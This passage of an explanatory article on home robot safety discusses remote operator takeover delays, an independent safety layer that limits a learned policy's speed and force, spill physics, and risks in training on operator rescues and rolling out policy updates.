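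The operator also has to notice the alarm and understand the scene before taking over, which probably takes several seconds. Published measurements for home robots are scarce. A company could measure the delay with the method in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), which compares the moment an operator steps in with the moment of a planned failure. If a takeover took ten seconds, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel five metres in that time. The robot therefore has to reach a safe state by itself and wait there for help.

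The wait also depends on how many robots each operator looks after. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots in a Shanghai laboratory. One took control remotely through a headset, while the other walked among the robots, called for takeovers and reset the scenes. A home has no trained second person, so the remote operator would depend on the failure detector or the family to call for a takeover.

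Suppose one operator oversees twelve home robots, and each robot needs three minutes of help once an hour. The operator would be busy for more than half of the hour, and about half of the calls would have to wait. With three robots, only about one call in ten would wait. False alarms would add to the operator's workload. *Attune* (2026) points out that a badly designed screen can also overload operators and draw their attention to the wrong place.

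Privacy makes takeover even harder. A family may reasonably want the camera feed to stay off until the robot needs help, but the operator then joins without knowing what led to the alarm. As one compromise, the robot could keep the last 30 seconds of video on board, overwrite it continuously, and send it only after an alarm. Blurring people also protects the family's privacy, but the operator must still be able to tell where a child's hands are.

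### A safety layer that the policy can't override

Because remote help is slow, the robot needs automatic protection that works whatever the policy does. An independent safety layer between the policy and the motors provides this. If the policy commands 1 m/s and the limit is 0.25 m/s, the layer sends 0.25 m/s. It can cap force in the same way, or stop the robot at the edge of a forbidden area such as the top of the stairs. Ideally, the layer runs on its own computer with its own sensors.

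A layer that keeps the robot from hitting an approaching person has to account for stopping time. Ding and colleagues use a standard formula for the safe distance from a machine. Adding the robot's own speed gives the fastest it may move:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{S - C}{T} - K$$

Here $S$ is the distance at which the sensor detects the person, $C$ is a margin for an outstretched hand, $T$ is the total stopping time and $K$ is the person's walking speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 m/s. With a margin of 10 cm, a wheeled robot that stops in 0.3 seconds may move at up to 1.4 m/s when a person is 1 m away. A humanoid that needs 1.1 seconds to stop would have to begin stopping when the person was about 1.9 m away, which in many kitchens means whenever anyone is in the room.

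Engineers can calculate the reliability of most of this chain. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens design in which a pair of switches that cut the power fails dangerously about 1.5 times per billion hours. In a humanoid, the balancing program replaces those switches, and nobody has established a comparable figure for it. Digit 5 also relies on AI to detect people, so their safety depends on a learned program. Agility argues that developers must measure how often such programs fail and keep monitoring them after delivery.

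As with the blanket on the heater, a layer that monitors only speed, force and position would not detect the danger of a robot slowly carrying boiling water over a toddler's head. The layer can also cause a spill, because a hard stop tilts the water's surface. If the arm decelerates at $a$, the surface tilts by an angle $\theta$ with $\tan\theta = a/g$. Stopping from 0.5 m/s in 0.1 seconds means $a = 5$ m/s², which raises the water by about 2 cm at the edge of a mug 8 cm wide. Stopping in 0.5 seconds raises it by only 0.4 cm, but the arm travels 12.5 cm before it stops instead of 2.5 cm.

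The layer could use a lower speed limit whenever the robot carries a hot drink, so that it never has to brake hard. But recognising the drink would again require a learned program. A cautious design would treat every container as hot and full unless the robot had good evidence otherwise, although the robot would then carry empty cups very slowly.

### Learning from failures across many homes

When an operator rescues a robot in one home, the recording can help robots in all other homes. Zhai and colleagues' system records both the robot's own attempts and the operator's corrections. A program then cuts each attempt into stretches of progress, idling, mistakes and recovery. The next round of training uses only the progress and recovery, because a policy trained on whole recordings may learn to repeat the mistake that came before the rescue.

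After this training, the robots succeeded in 80 to 95% of attempts at four tasks and completed tasks 1.7 to 4.2 times as fast as before. These were laboratory tasks, and the results don't show whether a correction from one home works in another.

It might even do harm there. Suppose a drawer in one home sticks, and the operator frees it by pulling harder. If the policy learns to pull harder on any drawer that resists, it may do the same when a child's fingers are in the way. New training can also weaken old skills because the same parameters control every task, so a policy that gets better at opening drawers may get slightly worse at holding glasses.

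Updates spread such errors quickly. If a new version has a dangerous fault in one mission out of 1,000, then 10,000 robots doing three missions a day would produce about 30 dangerous events on the first day. Releasing the update to 100 homes first would reduce this to about one event every three days. But the trial would need about 3,000 missions, or ten days in those 100 homes, for a 95% chance that the fault appears at least once. With weekly updates like Sunday's, the next version would arrive before the trial ended.

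Developers can shorten the trial by replaying recorded near misses in simulation and comparing the new policy's movements with the old one's. They can also keep the previous version on every robot so that it can be restored, and leave the safety layer unchanged during routine policy updates. A new policy could still make the robot pull too hard on a drawer, but not with more force than the existing limit allows.
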